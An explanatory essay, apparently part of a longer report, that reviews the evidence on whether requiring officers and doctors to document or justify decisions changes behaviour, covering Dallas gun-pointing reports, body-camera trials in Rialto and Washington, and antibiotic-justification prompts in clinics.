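Studying one city over time avoids differences between departments, but other changes in the same years could still affect the results. Shjarback, White and Bishopp (2021), in *Can police shootings be reduced by requiring officers to document*, studied Dallas, whose rule took effect on 1 January 2013. They described the results in a newspaper article excerpted in Grits for Breakfast's *Why txlege should add point and report* (2021). Police shootings fell 15%, from an average of 15.3 a year in 2003–2012 to 13.0 a year in 2013–2018. These averages imply about 153 shootings in the ten years before the rule and 78 in the six years after it.

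Such a difference could easily be chance. If shootings happened independently of one another, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

√(15.3/10 + 13.0/6) ≈ 1.9 shootings a year

and the observed fall was 2.3. The better evidence is the course of the decline. The researchers found a statistically significant, gradual reduction that began in late 2015 and continued to the end of 2018.

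The campaign group Campaign Zero, in *Use of force policies associated with less police violence*, quotes the finding as a "gradual, permanent reduction". In the analysis of time series, this phrase describes the shape of a change. A standard model of it is

eₜ = ω + δ·eₜ₋₁

where eₜ is the effect in month t, ω is the effect in the first month and δ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the effect builds up. With invented values of ω = −0.1 and δ = 0.8, the rule would prevent 0.1 shootings in the first month, 0.18 in the second and eventually almost 0.5 a month. "Permanent" means that the series settled at a new level and had not gone back by the end of the data. It is not a forecast.

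In this model the effect starts immediately, whereas in Dallas almost three years passed before the decline began. If officers hesitated to draw because they wanted to avoid the form, they should have done so from 2013. A slow change in habits might take longer to appear, but by then the department's other changes could have taken effect too. It revised its rules on foot pursuits in September 2013 (Dallas Police Department, 2015). A presentation from the City of Dallas (2014) set out plans for a new use-of-force team and for some specialised teams to train monthly instead of annually. The police chief, David Brown, told Police Magazine that better training had contributed to a 40% drop in shootings by police.

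A later change fits the timing of the fall in shootings better than the pointing rule does. Rockwell, Bishopp and Orrick (2020), in *Do policy and training changes influence patterns of police use of force?*, studied a large southwestern department that changed its Taser policy and introduced de-escalation training in mid-2015. They did not name the department, but it was probably Dallas, since Bishopp worked for the Dallas police and also co-wrote the study of the pointing rule. If so, the training began only months before shootings started to fall.

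Rockwell and her colleagues analyzed force reports from 2013 to 2017 as an interrupted time series and found that reported uses of force rose after the changes. Officers may have used more force, perhaps of milder kinds, or they may have reported more of the force they used. Like the pointing study, this one had no comparison city.

Shjarback and colleagues looked at Dallas shootings in which the person had a gun or the officer thought so. Officers had mistaken something else, such as a phone, for a gun in 18% of these cases before the rule and 4% afterwards. This is consistent with officers drawing less readily and so having more time to see what a person was holding. But there were only about 78 shootings after the rule, so 4% means three mistakes at most, and better training could also have reduced them. The share of shootings in which an officer was hurt did not rise, and officer injuries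 fell slightly. The researchers said they could only speculate about why the rule might have worked.

### What San Francisco's reports could show

San Francisco began requiring reports on pointing after a disputed police shooting in the Bayview neighbourhood. Police Magazine's *Critics Slam San Francisco Police for Pointing Guns* (2017) reports that officers recorded pointing guns 3,130 times in the first 15 months, from January 2016 to March 2017. That was about seven times a day and nearly 70% of all recorded uses of force. The person was African American in nearly half of the cases, in a city where less than 6% of residents are black. Police officials said that the racial breakdown matched the pattern of arrests. Chesa Boudin, then a deputy public defender, said the figures showed that officers' "first instinct is to grab their gun".

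The reports gave both sides new figures to argue about. They could not show whether the rule had made officers more careful, because nobody had counted gun pointings before January 2016. The reported seven a day might have been half the earlier number, or the same.

Comparing cities doesn't fill the gap. Washington's police reported 292 pointings in 2018, according to the Police Advisory Commission, while San Francisco's total works out to about 2,500 a year. The departments probably counted different things, or officers reported less faithfully in one than in the other, because officers in one city are unlikely to point guns more than eight times as often as those in another of similar size. In Cubitt's data, gun displays made up about 4% of force incidents in Austin and about 15% in Baltimore and Dallas, far below San Francisco's 70%.

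Even a trend within one city can mislead. Washington's 2018 figure was 32% higher than 2017's, but its pointing policy dates from November 2017, so much of the increase may reflect officers getting used to the form. The content of the reports was more informative. In 35% of cases, officers wrote that the person had been compliant before they pointed the gun. Some of those people may have been armed robbery suspects, but these are obvious cases for a reviewer to question.

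Records of pointing also let researchers compare people police shot with people they might have shot. In *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot?*, Wheeler, Phillips and colleagues compared 207 Dallas shootings with 1,702 occasions when officers drew but did not shoot. Whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer was injured best predicted a shooting. Once an officer had drawn, African Americans were less likely than white people to be shot. That finding depends on whom officers draw on. Suppose officers draw on 100 white people and 200 black people, and shoot ten in each group. The black group's rate is half as high, but if officers had no good reason to draw on 100 of those 200 people, the lower rate reflects worse treatment.

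### No controlled study of the reporting duty

For *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025), Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues at the American Institutes for Research (AIR) searched for American studies of any policy, training or legal oversight meant to change how police use force. They screened 4,510 records and combined the results of 18 studies, none of which tested a duty to report. Ten were about body cameras, five were about training, and the other three covered the weapons available to officers, educational requirements for recruits, and federal oversight or court rulings. The review accepted only studies with a comparison group and data from 2000 onwards, which ruled out Fyfe's work and would rule out a before-and-after study of one city.

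The results for other reforms give some idea of what to expect from justification rules. Across all 18 studies, officers under a reform used force 11% less often than the comparison groups, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 25% reduction to a 5% increase. The reforms reduced force and complaints by 31% in the only two studies where officers or departments had volunteered, while the average change was close to zero in the ten where taking part was compulsory. This difference was not statistically significant. Still, officers do not volunteer for justification rules, so the 31% reduction is a poor basis for predicting their effect.

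Reports on pointing guns plausibly prevent some shootings, but the evidence is too weak to say how many. The comparison of departments and the Dallas study both support this effect, and neither found added danger for officers. However, selective adoption could explain the difference between departments, and training could explain the Dallas result. A research brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2023) called for studies that measure the causal effect of narrowly defined policies, and pointing rules would suit such a study well. The ten cities with rules in the Philadelphia commission's review adopted them at different times between 2007 and 2019. Researchers could use a difference-in-differences design to compare deaths in cities that had just adopted the rule with deaths in cities that had not yet done so, using an independent count such as Fatal Encounters.

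Studies of these rules would need to account for why each city acted when it did. Phoenix announced its rule in 2019, after 44 police shootings in 2018, according to SouthGATV's *Phoenix police must now document each time they point their gun at someone*. The city had averaged 21 a year from 2009 to 2017, so shootings would probably have fallen after 2018 even without the rule.

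## Body camera trials

A body camera records an encounter without requiring the officer to explain it. Camera trials therefore help separate two possible effects of a justification rule, that of being recorded and that of having to give a reason. If officers behave differently just because they are recorded, requiring a written reason may add little. If they don't, a rule that only creates records probably needs an addition, such as a required reason, a reviewer or a penalty.

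The evidence on cameras is also much stronger than the evidence on stop forms or gun reports. A police department that cannot equip every officer at once can assign the first cameras at random, and many departments have let researchers run trials this way.

In the simple model of an operator's decision, a camera adds almost nothing to the burden w, because the officer only has to press a button. It could raise p, because the encounter leaves a recording to review, and j, because a reviewer can compare the officer's account with the video. Researchers usually combine this fear of being caught with self-awareness, the tendency to follow social norms when one feels watched. Both effects require the officer to remember the camera. The camera might also calm the other person, but only if that person notices it. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and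 colleagues, 2020) cites three studies in which most people did not remember whether the officer had worn one.

### Rialto

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes the first randomised trial, which took place in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. Over a year from February 2012, the researchers randomly divided 988 patrol shifts into 489 with cameras and 499 without. All 54 frontline officers took part, and most would have worked both kinds of shift. On camera shifts they had to tell people that they were filming and record every encounter with the public, except those involving police informants or sexual assaults on minors.

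Officers reported using force in eight incidents on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without them. The estimated rate without cameras was 2.08 times the rate with them. Because the numbers are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.91 to 4.78, and includes 1, or no difference. If cameras had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 17 to eight would occur about 11% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a separate calculation that used force incidents per 1,000 contacts with the public.

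The fall from earlier years was much larger. Rialto's officers reported 65 to 70 uses of force in each of the three previous years and 25 during the trial. Complaints fell from 24 to three, two of which came from camera shifts. A full year would have about 34 uses of force at the rate on shifts without cameras, half the previous figure, and about 16 at the rate on camera shifts.

Ariel and his co-authors thought that officers had learned to restrain themselves on camera and carried the habit into their other shifts. But force fell across the whole department at once and there was no comparison city, so something else could explain the fall. Farrar, one of the three authors, was the police chief and managed the trial directly, and his interest in the use of force may have reduced it even without cameras.

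*Testing the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* reports a similar result from a six-month trial in a large British force. Researchers randomised 430 shifts and found that cameras halved the odds of officers using force during an arrest.

### Larger trials

Barak Ariel, the lead researcher in Rialto, then worked with a larger team to combine ten trials at eight police forces in Britain and the United States, including those in Rialto and Ventura in California, the English West Midlands and Northern Ireland. The trials involved 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating crime programmes. Officers were supposed to keep the camera on throughout the shift, except during certain sensitive incidents.

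On average, cameras had no effect on force. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* gives the effect as d = 0.021, with a 95% interval from −0.089 to 0.130. Here d is the difference between the averages for shifts with and without cameras, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much the results vary from shift to shift. The effect varied widely between places. Force was much less common on camera shifts in three trials, but it was more common at most sites.

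Assaults on officers per 1,000 arrests rose by about 14% (d = 0.176, interval 0.061 to 0.290). Ariel's team suggested that officers who feel watched may become too hesitant to take control of a situation. If so, monitoring can make officers less safe. But officers reported the assaults themselves, and an officer with video of a shove may be more likely to report it.

The Washington DC trial avoided two weaknesses of earlier designs because it was large and randomised officers instead of shifts. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (*Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, 2017) assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left 1,035 without them. The department required officers with cameras to start recording when they received a call or began any police action of their own. The researchers published their analysis plan before they saw the data, and two teams of statisticians worked separately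 to catch errors.

The Lab @ DC's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program* compared officers with and without cameras over about seven months in each police district. Officers without cameras reported 807 force incidents per 1,000 officers a year. Officers with cameras reported 74 more, with a 95% interval from 97 fewer to 244 more. That is 9% higher, with an interval from 12% lower to 30% higher. Complaints were also higher in the camera group, by 57 per 1,000 officers a year, but chance could explain that difference too.

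Applying the reported rates to the officers in the main analysis gives more than 900 force incidents in Washington, compared with 25 in Rialto. The Washington result rules out a halving of force in that city, but not a 10% reduction. Washington may have had less room to improve because the Justice Department had investigated its police for excessive force in the late 1990s and supervised reforms from 2001 to 2008. Residents also film the police with their phones, so the new cameras may have added little. The researchers tested this by looking at force at night, when other cameras capture less, and still found no effect.

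*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, the journal version of the study by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports small and insignificant effects in all seven police districts, although their normal levels of force and complaints differed a good deal. This makes it less likely that one unusual district hid a large effect elsewhere.

### Thirty studies combined

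Lum and colleagues gathered 30 studies completed by September 2019, 20 of them randomised trials. They did not use d, because for counts of events its value depends on how a researcher divides up the time. In one of their simulations it went from −0.23 to −1.45 when they grouped the same data by month instead of by day. They used a ratio of ratios:

RIRR = (T₂ / T₁) ÷ (C₂ / C₁)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the rates of an event in the camera group before and during the study, and C₁ and C₂ are the rates in the comparison group, whose officers had no cameras. With invented numbers, if use-of-force incidents fall from 100 to 80 in the camera group and from 100 to 90 in the comparison group, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89, a relative fall of 11%. The ratio is a difference in differences in proportional form. When a study had no data from before it began, the reviewers compared the two groups directly.

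| Outcome | Studies | Average change with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 26 | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints | 22 | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Assaults on officers and resistance | 15 | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |
| Arrests | 13 | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Activity that officers initiated | 8 | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |

Only the fall in complaints is statistically significant. Officers don't file complaints against themselves, so this figure is less open to manipulation than their force reports. But it could mean that officers or members of the public behaved better, or that people dropped complaints once they knew there was video. London's trial of about 2,000 officers also found a reduction, with 33% fewer allegations per officer in the teams with cameras, according to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police video.

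The average effect on use of force is small and uncertain, and the studies behind it disagreed widely. Excluding ten trials whose locations the researchers kept anonymous roughly doubles the estimated reduction, to 12.8%, but the interval still includes zero.

There is little sign that cameras discouraged officers from initiating activity. If officers had feared that extra activity on video could get them into trouble, they should have initiated less, but on average they did not. Results may differ by city. In Phoenix, officers with cameras initiated fewer contacts and received fewer complaints, but their use of force rose significantly, according to CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*.

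The newer review by Jefferys and colleagues, which drew mostly on camera studies, found complaints 18% lower across all types of reform combined. This was not statistically significant, as the interval ran from a 39% fall to a 12% rise. The reviewers also calculated that a similar future study would probably find a change in force between a 35% reduction and a 22% increase, so a department that adopts this kind of reform cannot be confident whether force will fall or rise. Results did not differ significantly between cameras, training courses and other reforms.

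### When officers choose what to record

The main explanation for the mixed results is that cameras work only when officers cannot choose when to switch them on. Officers who have that choice control which encounters are recorded, as they do when they decide whether to fill in a stop form, and they may leave out the encounters that most need a record.

Ariel's team proposed this after re-examining their ten trials. The instructions gave officers no choice about when to record, but some commanders let them decide anyway. Where officers followed the instructions, use of force was 37% lower on camera shifts than on other shifts, according to CrimeSolutions. Where officers with cameras chose when to record, it was 71% higher. Where neither group followed its instructions, the two kinds of shift differed little in practice, and there was no effect.

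Lum and colleagues grouped their wider set of studies in two ways, by how much choice the department's policy gave officers and by how closely officers followed the trial's rules.

| Studies in which | Number | Change in force with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gave little or no choice | 12 | −15.8% | −30.7% to +2.3% |
| Policy gave some choice | 2 | −59.2% | −84.2% to +5.7% |
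| Policy gave wide choice | 8 | +22.1% | −4.0% to +55.4% |
| Officers mostly followed the trial's rules | 5 | −29.2% | −46.4% to −6.5% |
| Officers often broke the trial's rules | 10 | +20.1% | −1.4% to +46.2% |
| Compliance was unclear | 11 | −17.1% | −32.8% to +2.2% |

Both groupings fit the explanation, and the differences were statistically significant. Recording policy was unrelated to complaints, arrests or assaults. The reviewers had no theoretical reason to expect a link, so they took this as support for the explanation.

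These comparisons call for caution because the researchers made them after the fact, and nobody randomly assigned departments to strict or loose recording policies. The wider review also includes the ten trials that suggested the idea, so it isn't an independent test. Lum and colleagues made about 30 such comparisons across their four main outcomes. Four looked significant, including the two in the table, but one or two should look significant by chance.

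Departments where officers ignore a trial's instructions probably differ in other ways too. If they are also lax about force reports, officers wearing cameras might report force that they would otherwise have left unrecorded, and reported force would rise on camera shifts even if real force stayed the same. This would not happen in a stricter department, where officers already report nearly everything. The pattern in the table could therefore come partly from differences in reporting.

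Washington is the clearest counterexample. Its policy left officers little choice about recording, and from September 2016 they also had to tell the dispatcher that the camera was on. Yokum and colleagues estimated that officers complied about 96% of the time even on the worst days, yet use of force did not fall. Their measure was crude because it compared daily counts of videos and calls, so two officers' videos from one call could offset a missing video from another. Still, officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for officers without them, so widespread failure to record is unlikely.

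Comparing recorded with unrecorded encounters could mislead, because officers may switch the camera on when an encounter is becoming violent, which would make the camera appear to cause the violence. *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation* (Huff, Katz and Hedberg, 2020) addresses this with instrumental variables, a method that, in its simplest form, divides the effect of being given a camera by the increase in recording that the camera produces. With invented numbers, if officers with cameras use force in five fewer encounters per 1,000, and they record 50% of encounters while the others record none, the estimated effect of recording is −5 ÷ 0.5 = −10 per 1,000. The calculation assumes that a camera has no effect while it is off, which is doubtful if cameras are meant to make officers feel watched.

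Switching a camera on might make an encounter worse if the other person takes it as a threat. A trial published in 2025 offers indirect evidence. Researchers put bright yellow warning stickers on some officers' cameras, and those officers used force more often than officers with plain cameras, especially in encounters that the police had initiated. Police1, a trade website, reported that the stickers may have raised tension or provoked defiance. The trial covered only one city and relied on officers' own reports of force, and officers with plain cameras may have told people about the cameras anyway.

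A direct test would randomly assign some units to record everything and others to choose when to record, with an independent count of uses of force in both groups. Until someone runs such a test, a strict recording policy is a reasonable precaution with uncertain benefits.

### Spillover between officers

Trials can underestimate the effect of cameras if the cameras also change the behaviour of officers who don't wear them. In a trial that randomises shifts, the same officer works some shifts with a camera and some without, and may carry habits from one to the other. In a trial that randomises officers, those without cameras often work beside colleagues who have them. Lum and colleagues judged that at least 24 of the 30 studies probably had one of these problems.

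In Washington, about a third of calls involved only officers with cameras, a third only officers without them, and a third a mixture. Officers without cameras therefore had a camera-wearing colleague at about half of their calls. If a camera reduces force by 20% at any call where one is present, and force is equally common at every type of call, force would fall by 20% among officers with cameras and by 10% among the others. The measured fall would be 11% (0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89), about half the real effect. That is just inside the lower end of the Washington interval, so spillover could conceal a moderate benefit there.

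Cameras might also change the culture of a whole department, including officers who never work near one. *Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea its name. Rialto's drop in force on both kinds of shift is consistent with it. Washington's results are not, because neither group's force or complaints changed noticeably after the cameras arrived. The Lum review also gives it little support, since the average fall in force was similar in studies with less risk of spillover (7.3%) and in the rest (6.8%), though only four studies were in the low-risk group.

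Comparing whole departments avoids the problem of colleagues influencing one another. *Are body cameras effective for constraining police after all?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents a study that did this with more than 1,000 American agencies. The study used differences in when agencies adopted cameras, which it attributes to administrative hurdles and slow procurement. Unlike the Washington trial, it concluded that cameras reduce force. The method assumes that the delays were unrelated to existing trends in the use of force, which may not hold for an agency that hurried to buy cameras after a scandal.

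### Who watches the footage

The trials provide much more evidence about whether officers recorded encounters than about whether supervisors watched the footage. Lum and colleagues found that no study had directly tested whether cameras strengthen a department's system for holding officers accountable.

The volume of footage alone makes complete review impractical. The average Washington officer with a camera uploaded 665 videos a year, each about 11 minutes long, for a total of roughly 122 hours. A sergeant with eight officers would need more than 24 full working weeks to watch it all. Watching one video per officer each month would cover less than 2% of the videos. With the model's invented numbers, reviewers had to check a fifth of entries to deter the weak use, which would mean 133 videos per officer each year.

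A department could instead watch the footage of every reported use of force. Officers in Washington each reported less than one such incident a year on average, so this would take little time. But it would not catch officers who used force without reporting it. Finding those cases requires watching some recordings that nobody has flagged, as New York's court-appointed monitor did when looking for unreported stops.

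Software could search more footage than supervisors can, but it also makes errors. *From Weapons to Events* cites two American departments that routinely used a system to analyse camera audio even though nobody had assessed its accuracy.

Officers may also learn from their own recordings. In Rialto they routinely watched their videos, and Ariel and colleagues suggested using the footage for coaching. Any resulting benefit would come from training, not from the threat of punishment, and a trial that compares officers with and without cameras cannot separate the two effects.

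### Cameras on top of written reports

Officers in both arms of these trials already had to report force. In Rialto, they reported any force beyond basic holds, including batons, Tasers and pepper spray. In Washington, they reported serious force, use of weapons, any force that caused injury or a complaint of pain, and takedowns even when nobody was hurt. The trials therefore compared written reports plus a camera with written reports alone.

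Cameras can have almost no added effect whether the reporting duty works well or not at all. Suppose officers would use force 100 times without either measure, a reporting duty cuts this to 60, and cameras then cut it to 57. The trial would find a 5% reduction, although the reporting duty had prevented 40 incidents. It would find the same reduction if the duty did nothing and cameras cut force from 100 to 95. We cannot use the trials to tell these cases apart, or to predict what would happen if a department replaced written reports with cameras.

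The body camera trials weaken one argument for justification rules, that people reliably restrain themselves once they know there will be a record. Thousands of officers knew they were creating video, and the average change in their use of force was small and uncertain. However, officers often decide to use force in seconds and under threat. A recording might have more influence on someone who has time to consider whether to go ahead.

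The results for force come from officers' reports, so cameras could also change how much force officers report without changing how much they use. In Washington, the camera group reported about 881 incidents per 1,000 officers a year, and the group without cameras reported about 807. If officers without cameras reported only 80% of their force and officers with cameras reported all of it, the true rates would be about 1,009 without cameras and 881 with them. Cameras would then have reduced force by 13%, even though reported force was 9% higher in the camera group. Yokum and colleagues recognised that cameras might increase reporting, but thought it implausible that unreported force had changed a lot when reported force had changed so little. Lum and colleagues thought this kind of bias was probably present in every study of force they reviewed.

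Street stops are a closer comparison with New York's 2013 order, after which officers reported far fewer weapon stops. Four studies in the Lum review counted stops or similar street interviews. These fell by an average of 12% with cameras, with an interval from a 37.5% fall to a 24% rise. The average fall depended on one study in Mesa, Arizona, where officers filled in special forms on randomly chosen days. Without that study, the average was a 1% increase.

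These figures could also hide a real fall. Lum and colleagues cite research suggesting that officers may leave up to half their self-initiated activity unreported, and officers with cameras may report more of it. Another randomised trial summarised by CrimeSolutions found that officers with cameras were less likely to make lawful stops and frisks, though they searched fewer people. Cameras might have made officers more careless, but they might also have led them to document weak stops they would previously have left unrecorded.

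## Doctors asked to justify antibiotic prescriptions

The camera trials could not show the effect of requiring people to explain themselves, but American researchers tested such a requirement on doctors. They randomly assigned some clinics to a version of the medical record system that prompted doctors for a written reason when they ordered an antibiotic for an illness that antibiotics do not help. The system logged each prescription even if the doctor left the reason blank.

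Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Acute respiratory infections accounted for about 10% of American outpatient visits and 44% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions, according to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013). Needless prescriptions expose patients to side effects and help resistant bacteria spread. Education, audits and financial incentives had generally cut prescribing by only about 10%. The researchers suspected that most doctors already knew the guidelines and prescribed anyway, partly because they felt patients expected a prescription.

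### How the prompt works

The prompt appears when a doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis such as a cold, acute bronchitis or influenza. It does not appear for patients with certain chronic conditions, such as heart failure or cirrhosis, because the guidelines may not apply to them. The doctor first sees a short summary of the guideline, then has to tick a box and type a reason in free text to go ahead with the order. The prompt includes a notice that the reason will go into the patient's record, where colleagues can read it.

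If the doctor types nothing, the software inserts "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" and the prescription still goes through. If the doctor cancels the order, no justification is needed and the software inserts nothing.

This rule differs from the police rules in several ways. The doctor has to give the reason before the prescription goes out, whereas a New York officer wrote it after the stop. No supervisor reads the entries and there is no penalty, so the doctor risks only that a colleague might open the record and think less of them. In the simple model, s is the embarrassment and p is the chance that a colleague looks. The automatic sentence also discourages doctors from leaving the box blank, because it looks more awkward in the record than a weak reason would.

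Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to work by signalling that the prescription goes against professional standards, exposing the doctor to colleagues' judgement, and making it easier not to prescribe. The trial tested all three together, so it can separate the effect of the written justification from the effects of training, new managers and court cases, but it can't separate the effect of writing from the effects of the reminder and the extra clicks.

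### The 2016 trial

Daniella Meeker, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues published the main results in the medical journal JAMA in 2016. The trial lasted 18 months and covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in and around Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers tested two other measures alongside the justification prompt. One, called suggested alternatives, was a pop-up list of non-antibiotic treatments. The other, peer comparison, was a regular email comparing each doctor's rate of unnecessary prescribing with that of the best 10%. Doctors outside the best 10% received the message "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics."

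The researchers used a factorial design, assigning each of the three measures separately. Practices received one of eight combinations, ranging from none of the measures to all three. This allowed each measure to be tested on about half the practices instead of a quarter. The researchers randomised whole practices and required each to have its own building, so that doctors with the prompt would not work beside doctors without it. Most of the camera trials lacked this protection.

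With the justification prompt, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. In the control group it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. The difference in differences is

(5.2 − 23.2) − (13.1 − 24.1) = −18.0 + 11.0 = −7.0 percentage points

and it was statistically significant. It amounts to one fewer unnecessary prescription for about every 14 visits of this kind.

The prompt's effect was less than half of the 18-point fall, because doctors without it also improved by 11 points. They had volunteered for a study of their prescribing and had been offered a short online course on the guidelines. Their clinics received about $1,200 for each full-time participant. Prescribing was also already declining. In a before-and-after comparison like Fyfe's of New York's shootings, all 18 points would have appeared to be the effect of the prompt.

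Even so, seven percentage points is a large effect at this level of prescribing. If the practices with the prompt had improved only as much as the control group, their rate would have fallen to about 12.2%. Their actual rate was 57% lower.

Peer comparison, which required no writing, had a statistically significant effect, while suggested alternatives, which interrupted the doctor with a pop-up as the justification prompts did, had none. This pattern suggests that doctors responded to what colleagues or researchers might think of them, and not just to an extra screen, but the evidence is weak because results for the two kinds of pop-up differed by only 1.3 percentage points. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, puts inappropriate prescribing at the end of the trial at 7.4% with suggested alternatives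 and 6.1% with justifications, against 14.2% in the control group.

### The pilot that found no effect

The same team had first tried the three measures at a single large clinic in Chicago, from February 2012 to January 2013. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, reported that the justification prompt made no detectable difference. The odds of an unnecessary antibiotic were 0.98 times as high with the prompt as without it, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 2.29, which is consistent with the prompt more than halving the odds or more than doubling them. The 28 clinicians in the trial, half of whom had the prompt, wrote only 46 unnecessary prescriptions during the trial year.

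There was also little unnecessary prescribing left to reduce. Across all 28 clinicians, the rate fell from 24.7% in the year before the trial to 5.2% during it. The four clinicians who received none of the three measures prescribed antibiotics at 7 of 57 such visits before the trial and 5 of 136 during it.

Ten doctors at the same clinic had declined to take part, and their prescribing rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. If conversations between doctors had spread the effect of the prompts to those who did not have them, these ten should have been affected too. Persell and colleagues therefore thought it more likely that the participants changed because they knew researchers were counting their prescriptions. Volunteers may also have been more willing to change than those who declined.

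Body cameras produced no such general improvement in Washington, although officers there also knew that there would be a record. One likely reason is that the doctors knew exactly which decision the researchers were counting and had guidelines against it, while a camera records everything, mostly for no particular viewer. A rule requiring justification for a specific kind of search is closer to the doctors' situation in this respect, provided the people under the rule agree on what a bad search is.

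The researchers also checked whether having to justify prescriptions deterred doctors from giving antibiotics that patients needed. They reviewed the records of patients who left without an antibiotic and came back within 30 days with a bacterial infection. In eight cases, an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped. None of the eight patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest harm.

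### Changing the diagnosis to avoid the prompt

The diagnosis triggers the prompt, so a doctor could avoid it by entering "sinusitis" instead of "cold." Because sinusitis and sore throats sometimes need antibiotics, this could also keep the prescription out of the count of inappropriate ones.

Doctors could produce the trial's result without changing treatment by relabelling a modest number of cases. Suppose they see 100 patients with colds and give 23 of them antibiotics. If they relabel 18 of those 23 as having sinusitis, the records show 82 colds and five antibiotic prescriptions, a rate of 6%. However, the records would also show more visits for sinusitis and a higher rate of antibiotic prescribing at those visits.

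Persell and colleagues looked for these traces in the pilot and found neither.

| Diagnosis | Share of respiratory visits, year before | Share, trial year | Antibiotic rate, year before | Antibiotic rate, trial year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics do not help (colds, bronchitis, flu) | 26.0% | 28.7% | 24.7% | 5.2% |
| Antibiotics may help (sinusitis, sore throat) | 24.9% | 24.3% | 50.3% | 44.7% |
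| Other respiratory diagnoses and symptoms | 49.1% | 47.0% | 40.2% | 25.3% |

The share of visits that could trigger the prompt rose slightly, and doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics in every category. The table pools all 28 clinicians, half of whom had no prompt, so it might miss a few clinicians relabelling visits to avoid it. But the prescribing rate across all respiratory visits fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, and relabelling could not have caused that drop.

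Doctors could also prescribe outside the visit, or without entering any diagnosis. The pilot counted only prescriptions at office visits, so it would have missed an antibiotic that a doctor refused at the visit and prescribed the next day after a phone call. Brown, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians’ Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing*, found that about 6% of 47,619 antibiotic prescriptions in a Chicago health system during the winter of 2018–19 had neither a visit nor a recorded infection. That share is small, but it was measured when doctors were not trying to avoid a prompt.

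### What the doctors typed

Researchers have studied the reasons doctors enter when they override drug-safety alerts, but the antibiotic trials measured how often doctors prescribed, not how good their reasons were. The results don't show whether doctors wrote careful explanations or a few stock words in the 5% of visits where they still prescribed. Stock wording cannot have been the main response to the prompt, because doctors who pasted the same phrase each time would have kept prescribing as before, and the rate would not have fallen below the control group's.

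Brown and colleagues read the notes for 2,298 of the prescriptions that had neither a visit nor a diagnosis. No prompt had required the doctors to give a reason, but the notes contained one for 92% of these prescriptions, most often that the patient had reported symptoms. The researchers then contacted the doctors behind 160 prescriptions with no recorded reason and received answers about 62. Of these, 19% were for travel, 19% were for the doctor's own relative, and 18% were for a diagnosis the doctor had made but not written down.

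The researchers judged 34% of these 62 prescriptions likely to be appropriate, 27% inappropriate and 23% possibly inappropriate, and could not classify the rest. A missing reason in the record is therefore weak evidence that the doctor had none. But doctors might well stop prescribing for relatives if they had to write it in a record that colleagues read. The doctors who did not reply may have had worse reasons than those who did.

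### After the prompts stopped

After the 18 months, the researchers ended all three measures and followed the same practices for another year, covering 7,489 visits for illnesses that antibiotics do not help.

| Measure | Inappropriate prescribing when the measures stopped | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Justification prompt | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
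| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

These estimates differ slightly from the trial's final figures, probably because they come from a separate statistical model. The gap between the justification and control groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, partly because the control group kept improving. The remaining 1.6-point gap could be due to chance. Only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the control group.

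The researchers suggested that doctors quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves. If writing reasons had taught doctors to think differently, or had set a new standard of practice, the effect should have lasted longer. The remaining explanations are the effort of writing a reason, the reminder, and the prospect of a colleague reading the reason, all of which end with the prompt. In Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), Linder, who led the follow-up, says it may make sense for clinics to keep the measures permanently.

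The effects of emails do not always last either. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 29 practices that received a training session and then feedback comparing doctors with their peers. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of respiratory visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% over the 14 months after the feedback stopped. About half of the reduction was lost, although the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened anyway.

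The prompt kept working while it was on. Prescribing still differed widely between the groups after 18 months, so doctors had not simply learned to type something and prescribe as before. A longer trial would be needed to show whether the effect lasts five years, which is closer to how long a police or government rule stays in force.

### Tests for older patients

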